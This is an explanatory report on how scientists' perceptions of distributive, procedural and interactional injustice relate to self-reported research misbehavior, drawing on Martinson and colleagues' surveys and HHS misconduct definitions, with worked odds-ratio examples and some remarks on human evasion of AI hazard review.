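# Scientists' perceived organizational injustice and self-reported research misbehavior

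## What do organizational injustice and research misbehavior mean?

Organizational justice is how fairly people believe their organization treats them, so a scientist can feel wronged by a decision that an outsider would call fair. Psychologists have studied such perceptions in ordinary workplaces since the 1960s. In the early 2000s, researchers who study scientific integrity began to ask whether scientists who feel unfairly treated break the rules of research more often. In a 2002 survey of scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, those who felt unfairly treated admitted to more misbehavior.

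The same question now arises for AI hazard review, in which an organization checks, before publication or release, whether AI research could help someone cause serious harm. Evasion means deliberately avoiding a required review or misleading the reviewers. It would matter because a dangerous result could then be published or released before anyone had weighed the harm. A researcher who objects, appeals, drops the work or resigns leaves the check in place.

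### Three kinds of justice

Suppose a cell biologist applies to a public agency for a grant and the agency turns her down. She may object to the decision, to how the agency made it, or to how its staff treated her. Organizational psychologists have a separate term for each complaint.

Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of outcomes, such as pay, grants, space and credit. Colquitt's *Organizational Justice* (2012) traces the idea to the psychologist J. Stacy Adams, who argued in 1965 that people compare the ratio of what they get to what they put in with someone else's ratio. The biologist makes this comparison when she looks up who won. She will probably feel cheated if the money went to a rival with a thinner proposal and a weaker record, but if the winners had plainly done more, she may be disappointed and still think the result fair. People also accept standards other than merit.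 They may favor equal shares when the goal is group harmony, or shares according to need when the goal is personal welfare, so she might accept losing to a new laboratory that would otherwise have to close.

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an organization makes decisions. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied legal disputes in the 1970s, argued that people regard a procedure as fair when they can voice their concerns to try to influence the decision. For the biologist, that would mean a chance to answer the reviewers' criticisms before the panel votes. In 1980, Gerald Leventhal extended the idea from legal disputes to the allocation of resources, which is much closer to her situation, and proposed six criteria for a fair procedure. *Breaking the silence* (Mohiya, 2026), a study of mistreatment at a Saudi multinational, restates all six. The examples in the table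 apply them to the rejected grant.

| Leventhal's criterion | What it requires | How a grant panel could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rules apply to everyone | The panel demands pilot data from her and waives them for a famous applicant |
| Freedom from bias | Decision makers keep self-interest and prejudice out | One reviewer runs a competing project |
| Accuracy | The decision rests on correct information | A reviewer misreads her sample size and marks her down for it |
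| Correctability | Someone can reverse a mistake | The agency hears no appeals |
| Representation | The people affected have a say | Nobody on the panel speaks for her field |
| Ethicality | The procedure meets ordinary moral standards | A reviewer copies her idea for his own laboratory |

Interactional justice is the perceived fairness of personal treatment, including respect and honest explanation. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag introduced the term in 1986 after studying how recruiters treat job applicants. Jerald Greenberg later split it into interpersonal justice, which covers courtesy and respect, and informational justice, which covers the honesty and adequacy of explanations. The biologist could receive a warm letter that hides the real reason for her rejection, or a curt one that states it accurately. A program officer could also make fun of her proposal while delivering a sound panel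 decision.

According to Colquitt, hundreds of studies have shown that people's sense of fairness is distinct from how favorable or satisfying they find an outcome, and many of those studies found that it helps explain their later behavior, including counterproductive behavior at work. Different kinds of justice also tend to go with different attitudes. In a 1989 study of pay raises at a manufacturing plant, Robert Folger and Mary Konovsky found that procedural justice better predicted employees' commitment to the company and trust in their supervisor, while distributive justice better predicted their satisfaction with their pay. If obedience to an institution's rules depends on commitment to it, procedural justice should affect obedience more than distributive justice does, though the plant study did not test this.

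People who think their outcomes are unfair (distributive injustice) usually think the procedures are unfair too (procedural injustice). Pooled studies put the correlation between the two perceptions at 0.50 to 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This overlap makes it hard to separate their effects when researchers enter both in one statistical model. The estimate for one can shrink to nearly nothing, or even change sign, merely because the other is in the model, and Colquitt warns that such estimates vary from one study to the next. A survey that links misbehavior to procedural but not distributive injustice is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference between them than it appears to be.

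The second complication is that respondents may have different sources of unfairness in mind. The biologist may resent the funding agency and admire her own department, or the reverse. Some researchers therefore ask separately about the organization and the supervisor, on the theory that people reciprocate fair treatment toward whoever gave it. Colquitt pooled 28 comparisons from three such studies and found the expected pattern in 18, which is only modest support. In all three studies, fair treatment by a supervisor predicted helpful behavior toward the organization better than fair treatment by the organization itself.

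### Effort-reward imbalance

Some surveys of scientists measure distributive injustice indirectly, with a questionnaire from research on stress. The German sociologist Johannes Siegrist developed the idea of effort-reward imbalance to explain why some jobs damage people's health. His questionnaire has one set of questions about effort, such as time pressure and workload, and another about reward, which covers pay, esteem, promotion and job security. The score is the ratio of effort to reward, corrected for the unequal number of questions in the two sets.

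One short version has three effort questions and seven reward questions, with answers from 1 (low) to 4 (high). Say that the biologist answers 3 to every effort question, for a total of 9, and 2 to every reward question, for a total of 14. Multiplying the reward total by 3/7 puts it on the same footing as the effort total:

9 ÷ (14 × 3/7) = 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5

A score of 1 means effort and reward are balanced, and a higher score means the person reports putting in more than they get back. A colleague who works just as hard but answers 3 to every reward question has a reward total of 21 and a score of 1.

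The measure fits distributive justice only loosely. Adams's theory requires a comparison with other people, which this ratio lacks. If everyone in the department scores 1.5, the biologist may feel exhausted without feeling singled out. The questions about esteem also touch on personal treatment, which is part of interactional justice. Siegrist's questionnaire has a separate scale for overcommitment, a tendency to overwork and be unable to let go of work. This scale describes the person more than the job, and researchers use it to test whether the same imbalance affects some people more than others.

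### Misconduct and questionable practices

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose Public Health Service includes the NIH, defines misconduct for US biomedical and behavioral research. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) took effect on January 1, 2025, and applies to allegations that institutions receive from January 1, 2026. It defines research misconduct as "fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism in proposing, performing, or reviewing research", or in reporting results. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Plagiarism means taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit. The definition excludes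 honest error and differences of opinion.

An institution's finding of misconduct requires three things besides the act itself. The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. The researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, where recklessly means with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The evidence must make the allegation more likely true than not.

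HHS kept the core definition of misconduct in its new regulation because that definition matches the federal policy of December 2000. Scientists who answered surveys later in that decade therefore worked under much the same definition as scientists do today. Their survey answers were not findings of misconduct, however, because nobody had examined their intent, their field's customs or their records.

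Official findings of misconduct are too few to replace surveys. In 2024, the HHS Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees these cases, received 713 allegations and closed 119 cases, six of them with a finding of misconduct, according to Mondaq's *Office Of Research Integrity Releases 2024 Annual Report*. Findings also cover only conduct that someone noticed, reported and could prove. Researchers therefore need surveys to learn what ordinary scientists do and whether resentful scientists misbehave more.

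Questionable research practices, such as poor record keeping or hiding data that contradict one's conclusions, fall short of misconduct but can still damage research. When HHS was revising the regulation, some commenters asked it to include these practices in the definition of misconduct. HHS declined, again to stay consistent with the 2000 policy. The regulation also excludes self-plagiarism and authorship disputes from misconduct, though many scientists would call a senior colleague's demand for unearned authorship a serious wrong. There is no federal list of questionable practices, so each survey team has to write its own, and the share of scientists who admit to such practices depends heavily on what the list includes. This report uses "research misbehavior" to mean both misconduct and questionable practices.

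One case shows why people disagree about where misconduct begins. A scientist measures thirty mice, decides that three readings look wrong, and leaves them out without saying so in the paper. Under the HHS definition, omitting data is falsification if the record then misrepresents the research. If she had good reason to think the instrument had failed, she can plead honest error or a difference of opinion, and her remaining fault is a poor record. If she dropped the readings because they spoiled her result, she falsified data. An observer would see the same act either way, and a survey question about dropping data would usually cover both.

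The second case is a reference that does not exist. Whether it counts as fabricated data depends on the kind of document it appears in. Generative AI tools sometimes invent citations, and ORI's August 2026 guidance covers misconduct proceedings that involve such tools. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct*, an invented citation in the background section of a grant application may not by itself be fabrication, because references there are generally not "data or results". In a literature review, the references are what the researcher set out to collect, so an invented one could support an allegation of misconduct. Universities also add their own refinements. The University of Maine's *Research Misconduct* page, for instance, exempts synthetic data used for testing from its definition of fabrication.

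### What the studies count

Studies of misbehavior measure three outcomes: what respondents admit to having done, what they report others have done, and what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. Readers, and sometimes researchers, confuse these outcomes.

The first two can give very different figures for the same workplace. Imagine a department of 100 scientists in which two have falsified data, and five different colleagues witnessed each of them. If everyone answers honestly, 2% admit to falsification and 10% report having seen it. Only the first figure measures how many people did it, and in practice it will be too low, because some of the guilty will deny it even on an anonymous form. Reports about others are also harder to interpret when the subject is injustice, because a scientist who resents the department may watch colleagues more closely or judge them more harshly, and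 colleagues who cheat and prosper may be the reason the department seems unfair. A link between feeling unfairly treated and seeing misconduct therefore does not show that the people who feel unfairly treated are the ones who misbehave.

In a vignette study, respondents read about a fictional researcher, perhaps one whose results fall short just before a deadline, and say what they would do in that position. The main advantage is that investigators can control the circumstances respondents read about. They can give a random half of the respondents a version in which the department has treated the researcher unfairly, and then compare the two halves' answers. But the method is less realistic, because respondents risk nothing by their answers and may misjudge what they would do with a career at stake.

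### How to read an odds ratio

Researchers in this field often report survey results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means they are lower in the first group.

Suppose that 20% of scientists who feel fairly treated admit to careless record keeping, and that the odds ratio for those who feel unfairly treated is 1.5. The odds in the first group are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375 for the second group, which is a share of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. Multiplying the percentage itself by 1.5 would give 30%, which is too high. For rare acts, such as fabrication, the two calculations give almost the same answer.

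When researchers measure injustice on a scale instead of comparing two groups, the odds ratio applies to each unit of the scale. If the odds ratio is 1.5 per point, the odds for two people who are two points apart differ by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, so readers need to know how large a unit is to interpret the ratio. Researchers usually report the ratio with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If that range includes 1, the two groups may behave alike.

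## What did the 2002 survey of NIH-funded scientists find?

Brian Martinson, a sociologist at the HealthPartners Research Foundation in Minneapolis, ran the survey with Melissa Anderson and Raymond De Vries. In 2005 they published a commentary in *Nature* on how many scientists admitted to misbehavior. Their 2006 paper on organizational justice relates those admissions to how fairly the scientists felt they were treated.

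According to Martinson, Anderson and de Vries (2005) in *Scientists behaving badly*, the little earlier evidence came from confirmed cases of misconduct, scientists' reports about their colleagues, or small, unrepresentative samples. Estimates from this work of how common fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are ranged from 1% to 2%. In 2002, the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) proposed a survey of behavior outside the narrow federal definition of misconduct, but a large association of biology societies and another of medical colleges objected. Martinson's team worked independently of that proposal at about the same time.

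### The focus groups

The team first held six focus groups with 51 scientists from several leading research universities. According to *Normal Misbehavior* (De Vries, Anderson and Martinson, 2006), they did this because people who want to protect the integrity of science usually concentrate on fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, which are serious but rare, and seldom ask researchers which behavior troubles them most. The answers surprised the team at first. De Vries recalled in a press release (Newswise, *Americans love competition*) that scientists described misbehavior as routine and that group after group told the same stories.

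*Scientists say rules and pressures to produce lead to everyday misbehaviors*, an article based on an interview with De Vries, retells two of the stories about unfair treatment. In one, a young researcher presents an idea at a conference and later hears that a senior scientist elsewhere put it in a grant application and won the money. In the other, reviewers give an application a bad score, and then someone else gets funding for the same idea in the first round. De Vries heard the second story so often that he wondered whether it was almost a myth. Even if it were a myth, it would matter to a study of perceived justice, because a scientist who believes that reviewers steal ideas will regard peer review as unfair whether or not anyone has stolen hers.

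Participants also described pressure that came more from money than from unfairness. De Vries gives the example of a professor who is pressured to use a method she does not consider good science, but who needs the funding to keep her laboratory going. If she gives in, she does bad research by her own standards without fabricating anything or breaking an obvious rule. The team wanted a questionnaire that could detect such cases, which the federal definition of misconduct would not cover.

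The team based its survey questions on the behaviors that most worried the scientists in the focus groups. It then asked six compliance officers, who enforce research rules at five universities and one independent research organization, how likely each behavior was to get a scientist into trouble with the institution or the federal government. The survey's "top ten" behaviors were those that all six officers thought likely to bring a sanction and at least four thought very likely to. Several of the others, such as poor record keeping, were closer to carelessness.

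Compliance officers ranked the behaviors, so a respondent could admit to one of the top ten without thinking it serious or knowing that it was punishable. News of the survey was sometimes unclear about who had done the ranking. Bioethics Today's *Scientists Behaving Badly*, for instance, described the top ten as behavior that scientists themselves believed would probably get them into trouble.

### The sample and the questions

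The team drew two random samples from NIH databases of funded research. One sample was of mid-career scientists who had recently won their first R01, the NIH's research-project grant. The other was of early-career scientists who had recently held NIH support for postdoctoral training, through either their own fellowship or a grant to their institution.

| | Mid-career | Early-career |
|---|---|---|
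| How they entered the sample | First R01 grant, 1999–2001 | Postdoctoral training support, 2000 or 2001 |
| Questionnaires mailed | 3,600 | 4,160 |
| Questionnaires deliverable | 3,409 | 3,475 |
| Usable responses | 1,768 | 1,479 |
| Response rate | 52% | 43% |
| Average age | 44 | 35 |
| Position | 51% associate professor or higher | 58% postdoctoral fellow |

Together the two groups returned 3,247 usable questionnaires, 47% of those delivered. Martinson and his colleagues considered this response rate comparable to those of other mail surveys of professionals. They never linked answers to respondents' identities, but they suspected that scientists who had misbehaved were less likely to reply and that some who replied hid what they had done. They therefore regarded their estimates as conservative.

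Respondents answered yes or no to whether they had engaged in each behavior in the past three years. The results therefore show how many respondents engaged in a behavior, but not how often. A scientist who once left a contradictory result out of a paper would give the same answer as one who did so every few months.

In a set of ethics cases for scientists to discuss, NIH (2006) pointed out that the team had not published the survey questions or the accompanying introduction and instructions. The introduction and instructions could have affected the answers. For example, a respondent who read an introduction about fraud might have taken a question about dropping data to mean dishonest deletion, while one who read about everyday laboratory work might have included every reading they had ever discarded.

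Martinson's sample was also limited to scientists with NIH support. This excluded most physicists and engineers, most scientists in private companies, and anyone who had applied for NIH money and never received it, a group that may have had the strongest sense of injustice. In a June 2005 news report that ENN carried, Mark Frankel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that the results did not surprise him but that they covered only part of the scientific community.

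### What the scientists admitted

Thirty-three percent of respondents said they had engaged in at least one of the top ten behaviors in the previous three years, but very few admitted to the worst of them. A 2005 blog post, *"Scientists Behaving Badly" and "Unreasonable Managerial Demands"*, reproduces some of the figures from the commentary. Agres, in *Ain't Misbehavin'?*, gives other figures from *Normal Misbehavior*, which combined the focus groups with survey results on everyday misbehavior.

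| Behavior in the past three years | Share admitting it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying or "cooking" data | 0.3% | Blog post |
| Ignoring major human-subject requirements | 0.3% | Blog post |
| Failing to present data that contradict one's own earlier research | 6.0% | Blog post |
| Circumventing minor human-subject requirements | Nearly 8% | Bioethics Today |
| Improperly assigning authorship credit | 10.0% | Blog post |
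| Deleting outlying data points | 15.3% | Agres |
| Changing a study's design, methodology or results under pressure from a funder | 15.5% | Blog post |
| Cutting corners to complete a project | 23.0% | Agres |
| Keeping inadequate records | 27.5% | Agres |
| Ignoring minor laboratory safety rules | 36.1% | Agres |
| Failing to follow the rules of a research grant | 51.7% | Agres |

About 0.3% of the 3,247 scientists in the sample, or roughly ten people, reported falsifying data, so the survey provides almost no information about what kind of scientist does this. For example, if five of the ten would be expected to feel unfairly treated when injustice made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would still occur by chance about a third of the time. Any link between injustice and misbehavior in these data must therefore come mostly from more common, milder behaviors.

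The share who deleted outlying data points may mix honest judgments with falsification, as in the case of the thirty mice.

Critics raised a similar problem with the most common behavior in the top ten. In a letter to the American Society for Microbiology, they objected that the questionnaire put changing a study's design, methodology or results into one item, although changing results is very different from changing design or methodology. A scientist who agreed to a funder's reasonable request for a larger sample could truthfully answer yes. Without this item, the overall share would be somewhere between 17.5%, if none of the 15.5% who admitted to it had admitted to anything else in the top ten, and the original 33%, if all of them had.

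The two questions about human-subject rules come closest to measuring evasion of a required review. Ignoring major requirements was as rare as falsification, while nearly 8% had circumvented requirements they considered minor. The second figure probably understates the rate among scientists subject to such rules, because many biomedical researchers work only with cells or animals. If half of the respondents did no research on people, for example, the rate among the other half would be nearly 16%. But getting around a minor requirement, such as a form or a deadline, is very different from hiding a dangerous study from its reviewers.

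Of the mid-career scientists, 38% reported at least one of the top ten behaviors, compared with 28% of the early-career scientists, an odds ratio of about 1.6. If the two groups were alike, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand samples. Mid-career scientists also admitted more often to every behavior on which the groups differed significantly.

Martinson and colleagues offered several possible explanations for the gap but did not claim to know which was right. Senior scientists may have more opportunities to misbehave, see less danger of being caught, or have trained when standards were different. Early-career scientists, whose positions are less secure, may also have been more reluctant to admit what they had done. The gap fits poorly with a simple theory that hardship causes misbehavior, because postdoctoral fellows generally have lower pay and less security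 than associate professors, yet they admitted to less. But hardship is different from perceived injustice, and a professor who has spent years competing for grants may feel more wronged than a newcomer who still expects to succeed.

In a newspaper report, Lerner (2005) quotes Martinson as doubting that a few "bad apples" could explain why a third of respondents admitted to a serious violation. He suspected that heavy regulation and the pressure to win grants and produce results were compromising scientists' ethics. The prevalence figures alone cannot establish this, because they don't show why people misbehaved. To test the idea, his team had to compare scientists who saw their working environment differently.

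### The three hypotheses of the justice paper

The *Nature* commentary mentioned in passing that the team had found significant associations between misbehavior and perceived inequities in how science distributes resources. Martinson, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Scientists' Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors*, developed this into three hypotheses:

1. Scientists who perceive more distributive injustice report more misbehavior.
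2. Scientists who perceive more procedural injustice report more misbehavior.
3. These links are stronger where the injustice threatens a person's identity as a scientist.

The identity hypothesis makes a more specific prediction than the other two. It predicts that unfair treatment is more closely linked to misbehavior among scientists whose place in the profession is less secure. If a tenured professor and a postdoctoral fellow both lose a grant competition they consider rigged, the professor will be annoyed, but nobody will doubt that he is a scientist. The fellow may have to leave research, and the decision could make her doubt that she ever belonged there.

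The team used main effects to test the distributive and procedural hypotheses, and interactions to test the identity hypothesis. A main effect is the general link between injustice and misbehavior. An interaction means that this link is stronger for some kinds of scientists than for others. The following figures are invented to show how one can occur without the other.

| Invented example | Share admitting misbehavior, fairly treated | Share admitting misbehavior, unfairly treated | Odds ratio |
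|---|---|---|---|
| Secure identity as a scientist | 30% | 35% | 1.26 |
| Threatened identity as a scientist | 30% | 45% | 1.91 |

In both rows, more of the unfairly treated scientists admit to misbehavior, as the distributive and procedural hypotheses predict. The odds ratio is also larger in the second row, as the identity hypothesis predicts. If both rows showed 30% and 35%, injustice would still be linked to misbehavior, but a threat to identity would make no difference. An interaction is usually harder to detect than a main effect because researchers must split the sample into smaller groups and compare one uncertain difference with another.

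### What counted as an unfair procedure

The team focused on the procedures by which science distributes scarce resources. In the *Nature* commentary, Martinson and colleagues located these procedures in peer review, in the funding and publishing system, and in the markets for research positions, graduate students, journal pages and grants. The team kept this focus afterward. Its follow-up grant, as listed in the research funding database Grantome, describes procedural injustice as unfair decision-making about resources. One of the grant's long-term aims was to develop better measures of scientists' perceptions of procedural justice, so the team evidently thought its existing measures could be improved.

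Allocating resources is a different task from overseeing research. A grant panel chooses among competing applicants and rejects most of them. An institutional review board (IRB) or a hazard review decides whether a particular piece of work may go ahead or become public, and it can approve every project it sees. The same six criteria for a fair procedure could apply to both, since either kind of reviewer may be biased, inconsistent or badly informed. But a scientist might resent how her university divides laboratory space and still trust its safety committee, or the reverse.

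A second difference is who the misbehavior harms. A scientist who thinks grant reviewers are biased and then keeps careless records is most likely to harm her colleagues and those who later rely on her work. She has not evaded or harmed the reviewers. If unfair treatment does lead to such behavior, the effects reach well beyond the decision she resents. Evading a hazard review seen as unfair would be a more direct response, because it targets the procedure that caused the complaint. A direct response might be more likely than an indirect one, but it would also be more deliberate and possibly more dangerous for the person who tries it.

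### Which hypotheses held

According to the abstract of the 2006 justice paper, perceived violations of distributive and procedural justice were positively associated with scientists' reports of their own misbehavior. This matches the hypotheses about outcomes and procedures. The abstract doesn't include a result for the identity hypothesis.

The abstract's conclusion is also easy to read as causal: scientists who believe they are being treated unfairly "are more likely to behave in ways that compromise the integrity of science." The evidence is an association between answers to one questionnaire, which cannot by itself show that the sense of injustice came before the misbehavior.

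A positive association between unfair treatment and misbehavior is enough to make injustice worth studying, but predicting how often people will misbehave in a new setting also requires knowing how large the association is. In the survey as a whole, 33% of scientists admitted to a top-ten behavior. If unfair treatment multiplied the odds by 1.2 in a group with that rate, the share would rise to 37%, a difference too small for a department head to notice. If it doubled the odds, the share would rise to about 50%, and unfair treatment would be one of the first things to look at when trying to reduce misbehavior. The odds ratio of 1.6 between the two career groups falls between these cases.

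It is also hard to tell which kind of injustice matters more, because scientists who perceive one usually perceive the other. A scientist who has just lost a grant may report both because of that one experience.

### Other patterns in the same data

Factors other than injustice were also linked to misbehavior in this survey. A paper on mentoring and ethics training, *What Do Mentoring and Training in the Responsible Conduct of Research Have ...* (2007), examined eight categories of problematic behavior using logistic regression, which estimates odds ratios while holding other characteristics constant, in this case gender, field, type of doctoral degree and whether the degree was international.

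Among early-career scientists, those who had received mentoring on ethics, research or personal matters had lower odds of problematic behavior, while those mentored on finances and professional survival had higher odds. Mentors who give advice on finances and survival may teach young scientists to bend the rules, or young scientists who are already struggling may seek out such advice. The second explanation would fit the idea that a harsh environment leads to both the advice and the misbehavior.

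Early-career scientists who had received training in research ethics were more likely to report problematic handling of data. Mid-career scientists who had both taken separate ethics courses and received training as part of their other work were less likely to report problems with policies, the use of funds and cutting corners. The training more likely taught early-career scientists to recognize problematic data handling than to practice it, so they may have answered yes where an untrained colleague would have answered no. The results on injustice could have the same problem if scientists who are alert to unfairness are also more alert to their own lapses.

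*Normative dissonance in science* (2007), which draws on the same 3,247 scientists, compared the ideals they professed with how they saw themselves and others behave. On average, they thought that other scientists violated the norms of science more than they followed them, and behavior that violated the norms was more common in fields that respondents described as competitive. A scientist who believes that her rivals for grants and positions are breaking rules she is expected to follow has a reason to feel unfairly treated, even if her department has done nothing wrong, and an excuse to break the rules herself. Competition could therefore produce both the sense of injustice and the misbehavior, in which case the two would appear together in a survey even if neither caused the other.

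## What did the 2006–2007 survey of university faculty add?

In 2006 and 2007, Martinson's team mailed a second survey to 5,000 randomly chosen faculty members in biomedical and social science departments at 50 leading US research universities. The team had found the scientists for its 2002 survey through NIH funding records. Sampling from faculty instead allowed the team to include social scientists and professors with no federal grant, but it left out postdoctoral fellows, who had made up most of the early-career group in 2002.

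In *The Importance of Organizational Justice in Ensuring Research Integrity*, Martinson, Crain and colleagues (2010) used this survey to find that faculty who felt fairly treated at work reported more "ideal" behavior and less misbehavior and misconduct. The main result of the 2002 survey therefore held in a different population. But the same team ran both surveys and relied on scientists' self-reports each time, so the second was not an independent check. The abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size.

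### What the team planned to test

NIH paid for the survey through a grant that began in September 2005 and provided $225,000 in its first year. The project summary, NIH (2005), contains two predictions that the team made before mailing any questionnaires, so it could not have based them on the answers. The first was that scientists who considered decisions about resources unfair would show "corrective responses", such as misbehavior in research. The word "corrective" implies that the misbehavior makes up for something. For example, a professor who thinks a panel cheated her out of a grant might exaggerate her preliminary results in the next application to get what she feels she is owed. The second was that scientists who considered the decisions fair would be more likely to meet the highest standards of integrity.

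The team planned to measure procedural justice separately for the academic department, the university, and the outside bodies that affect a scientist's research. A sociologist may trust the head of her department, resent the dean who cut her research time, and think federal rules on interviews are absurd. If the survey combined these opinions into a single fairness score, nobody could tell which of them was linked to her conduct. The team wanted to recommend changes at the level most strongly linked to misbehavior, since training department heads would do little good if the main grievance were with a federal agency.

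The team also planned to examine again whether scientists' social identity affected the link between injustice and conduct.

### How much misbehavior the faculty reported

A companion paper from the same survey, *Institutions' expectations for researchers' self-funding, federal grant holding, and private industry involvement* (2009), compared faculty by their sources of money. The odds ratios in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

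| Behavior reported | Groups compared | Shares | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten serious misbehaviors | Ties to private industry / none | 28.5% / 21.5% | 1.5 |
| Misconduct | Ties to private industry / none | 12.2% / 7.1% | 1.8 |
| Not always reporting financial conflicts | Ties to private industry / none | 4.0% / 1.4% | 2.9 |
| Careless or inappropriate review of papers or proposals | Federal funding / none | 9.6% / 3.9% | 2.6 |

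The misconduct figures are far higher than the 0.3% who admitted to falsifying data in 2002. Faculty at leading universities are unlikely to have become so much more dishonest in four years, so the misconduct category probably covered more than the single question about falsification did. At 7%, a group of 1,000 respondents would include 70 who admitted to misconduct, compared with about three at the 2002 rate for falsification. The later survey could therefore provide more evidence about the link between injustice and misconduct, but the 2010 result probably applies to a broader and milder range of acts.

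Faculty were more likely to report serious misbehavior and careless behavior if they had federal research funding or if their universities expected them to bring in outside grants. These results don't fit easily with a simple account in which grievance drives misbehavior, because scientists without grants might be expected to feel the most wronged. But some of those scientists may never have applied for a grant, and others may do little research and so have few chances to break its rules.

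The expectation to raise money, like competition in the 2002 data, could cause both the sense of injustice and the misbehavior. A professor who must win grants to keep her position may see the system as unfair, and may also cut corners to produce the results that reviewers want.

Nearly one in ten federally funded researchers admitted to reviewing a paper or proposal carelessly or inappropriately, which suggests that some complaints about peer review are justified. This is a share of researchers, not of reviews, so a typical applicant's risk of receiving a bad review could be higher or lower.

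### Ideal behavior

The 2010 paper also related perceived fairness to "ideal" behavior, which means following good research practice. A scientist can avoid misconduct and still fall short of this standard, for instance by giving little thought to whether someone else could check her work. If fair treatment encourages good conduct as well as discouraging bad conduct, it benefits an organization in more ways than reducing violations.

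Scientists who felt unfairly treated also reported lower levels of ideal behavior, which is some evidence against the explanation that they simply do more research. Doing more research could lead to more disputes over resources and more opportunities to misbehave, but it should also give them more opportunities to behave well. This argument is weaker for questions about whether someone *always* does the right thing, such as reporting financial conflicts, because a busier scientist has more chances to slip.

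Differences in candor are harder to rule out. Some people may present everything in a good light, describing their department as fair, claiming ideal behavior and denying misbehavior. More self-critical or discontented people may do the reverse. The survey would then show the same pattern for both kinds of conduct even if fairness affected neither. The agreement between the two results is therefore weaker evidence that fairness affects conduct than it would be if the two had been measured separately, for example with a questionnaire about fairness and an audit of laboratory records.

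### Overcommitment and feelings

Martinson and colleagues tested whether overcommitment changes the strength of the link between unfair treatment and misbehavior. They found that overcommitment and perceived unfairness interacted in ways associated with more reported misbehavior. This suggests that unfairness mattered more for scientists who could not let go of their work. On this reading, if two professors both think the university wrongly denied them laboratory space, the one who works through the weekend and broods over the decision would be more likely to respond by breaking a rule than the one who goes home and forgets about it.

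The overcommitment result resembles the identity hypothesis but does not test it, because overcommitment and insecurity can occur separately. A tenured professor with a secure reputation, for example, can be badly overcommitted. The grant summary also doesn't mention overcommitment, so there is no record that this result was predicted before the survey.

The team also examined whether unfair treatment leads to misbehavior by making people angry or miserable, which psychologists call mediation. According to the paper's keywords, the team used a path model, in which researchers specify a chain of influences and estimate the strength of each step.

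Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that each extra point of perceived unfairness goes with 0.4 more points of negative feeling. Suppose also that, among people who perceive the same amount of unfairness, each extra point of negative feeling goes with 0.2 more misbehaviors. The path through feelings is the product of the two steps:

0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

If each additional point of perceived unfairness is associated with 0.10 more misbehaviors in total, feelings account for 0.08 of that, or 80%. The remaining 0.02 could come from something else, such as a calm decision that the rules no longer deserve respect.

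The keywords also include "mediated moderation", which combines mediation and moderation. Here it would mean that unfairness is more closely tied to misbehavior among overcommitted scientists because they react to it with stronger negative feelings. The abstract reports that overcommitment went with negative feelings, which is one part of such an explanation. But a mediation result would also have to link unfairness to negative feelings and those feelings to misbehavior, and the abstract reports neither link.

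Research on other workplaces makes it plausible that unfair treatment affects behavior through feelings. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) pooled 493 separate samples and found that positive and negative feelings helped explain the links between justice and behavior at work. But few such studies involve research misbehavior, and scientists might differ from other employees. As in the 2002 survey, the order of events is uncertain, because a scientist who has broken a rule may feel guilty and then decide that the department treated her badly.

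### How the predictions fared

The table compares the plans of 2005 with the results in the abstract of the 2010 paper.

| Plan in the grant summary | Result in the 2010 abstract |
|---|---|
| Perceived unfairness goes with misbehavior | Supported |
| Perceived fairness goes with high standards | Supported, for self-reported "ideal" behavior |
| Social identity affects these links | No result given; overcommitment did interact with unfairness |
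| Separate estimates for department, university and outside bodies | One result for workplace justice overall |

The predictions also became broader. The grant was about procedural justice, whereas the 2010 abstract uses the term "organizational justice" and refers to fair treatment in general. The results may therefore include complaints about pay or disrespect as well as about decision-making procedures.

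The team had hoped to develop a better measure of procedural justice. Its best-known later instrument instead measures the climate for responsible research in a department or institution, a related but broader concept. *Development and validation of the Survey of Organizational Research Climate (SORC)* reports that researchers sent this questionnaire and measures of organizational justice to 2,837 faculty and postdoctoral fellows at 40 academic health centers in the second half of 2009. Their analysis divided research climate into seven subscales. An institution could use its results as a baseline and repeat the survey after a reform to see whether the climate had improved.

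### The regulatory level

Of the three levels, the regulatory one is closest to AI hazard review, because a regulator can require changes to research or stop it. But the grant summary grouped regulatory bodies with funding agencies and disciplinary organizations, so a biologist might rate this level as unfair because she had lost a grant, even if no regulator had ever delayed her work. The 2010 paper describes the level more narrowly, as fair treatment by "relevant regulatory bodies", which is a better match for hazard review.

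Even under the narrower description, institutional review boards (IRBs) are hard to classify. They apply federal rules, but their members often work for the same university as the researcher. A psychologist whose IRB has held up her study for six months could blame the federal government for the rules, the university for the slow committee, or both. Her answer at the regulatory level would reflect her experience of review only if she considered the IRB part of the regulatory system. Hazard review inside an AI company raises the same problem, since employees may not distinguish the reviewers from management.

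The most important question is whether unfairness at the regulatory level predicts misbehavior after accounting for unfairness in the department and university. The combined result in the 2010 abstract is not enough to answer it. People who resent one part of their working life often resent the others, so unfairness in the department could explain an apparent link between regulatory unfairness and misbehavior. The invented figures below, for 1,000 professors, show how this could happen.

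| Invented example | Professors | Share admitting misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Department unfair, regulators unfair | 300 | 40% |
| Department unfair, regulators fair | 100 | 40% |
| Department fair, regulators unfair | 100 | 20% |
| Department fair, regulators fair | 500 | 20% |

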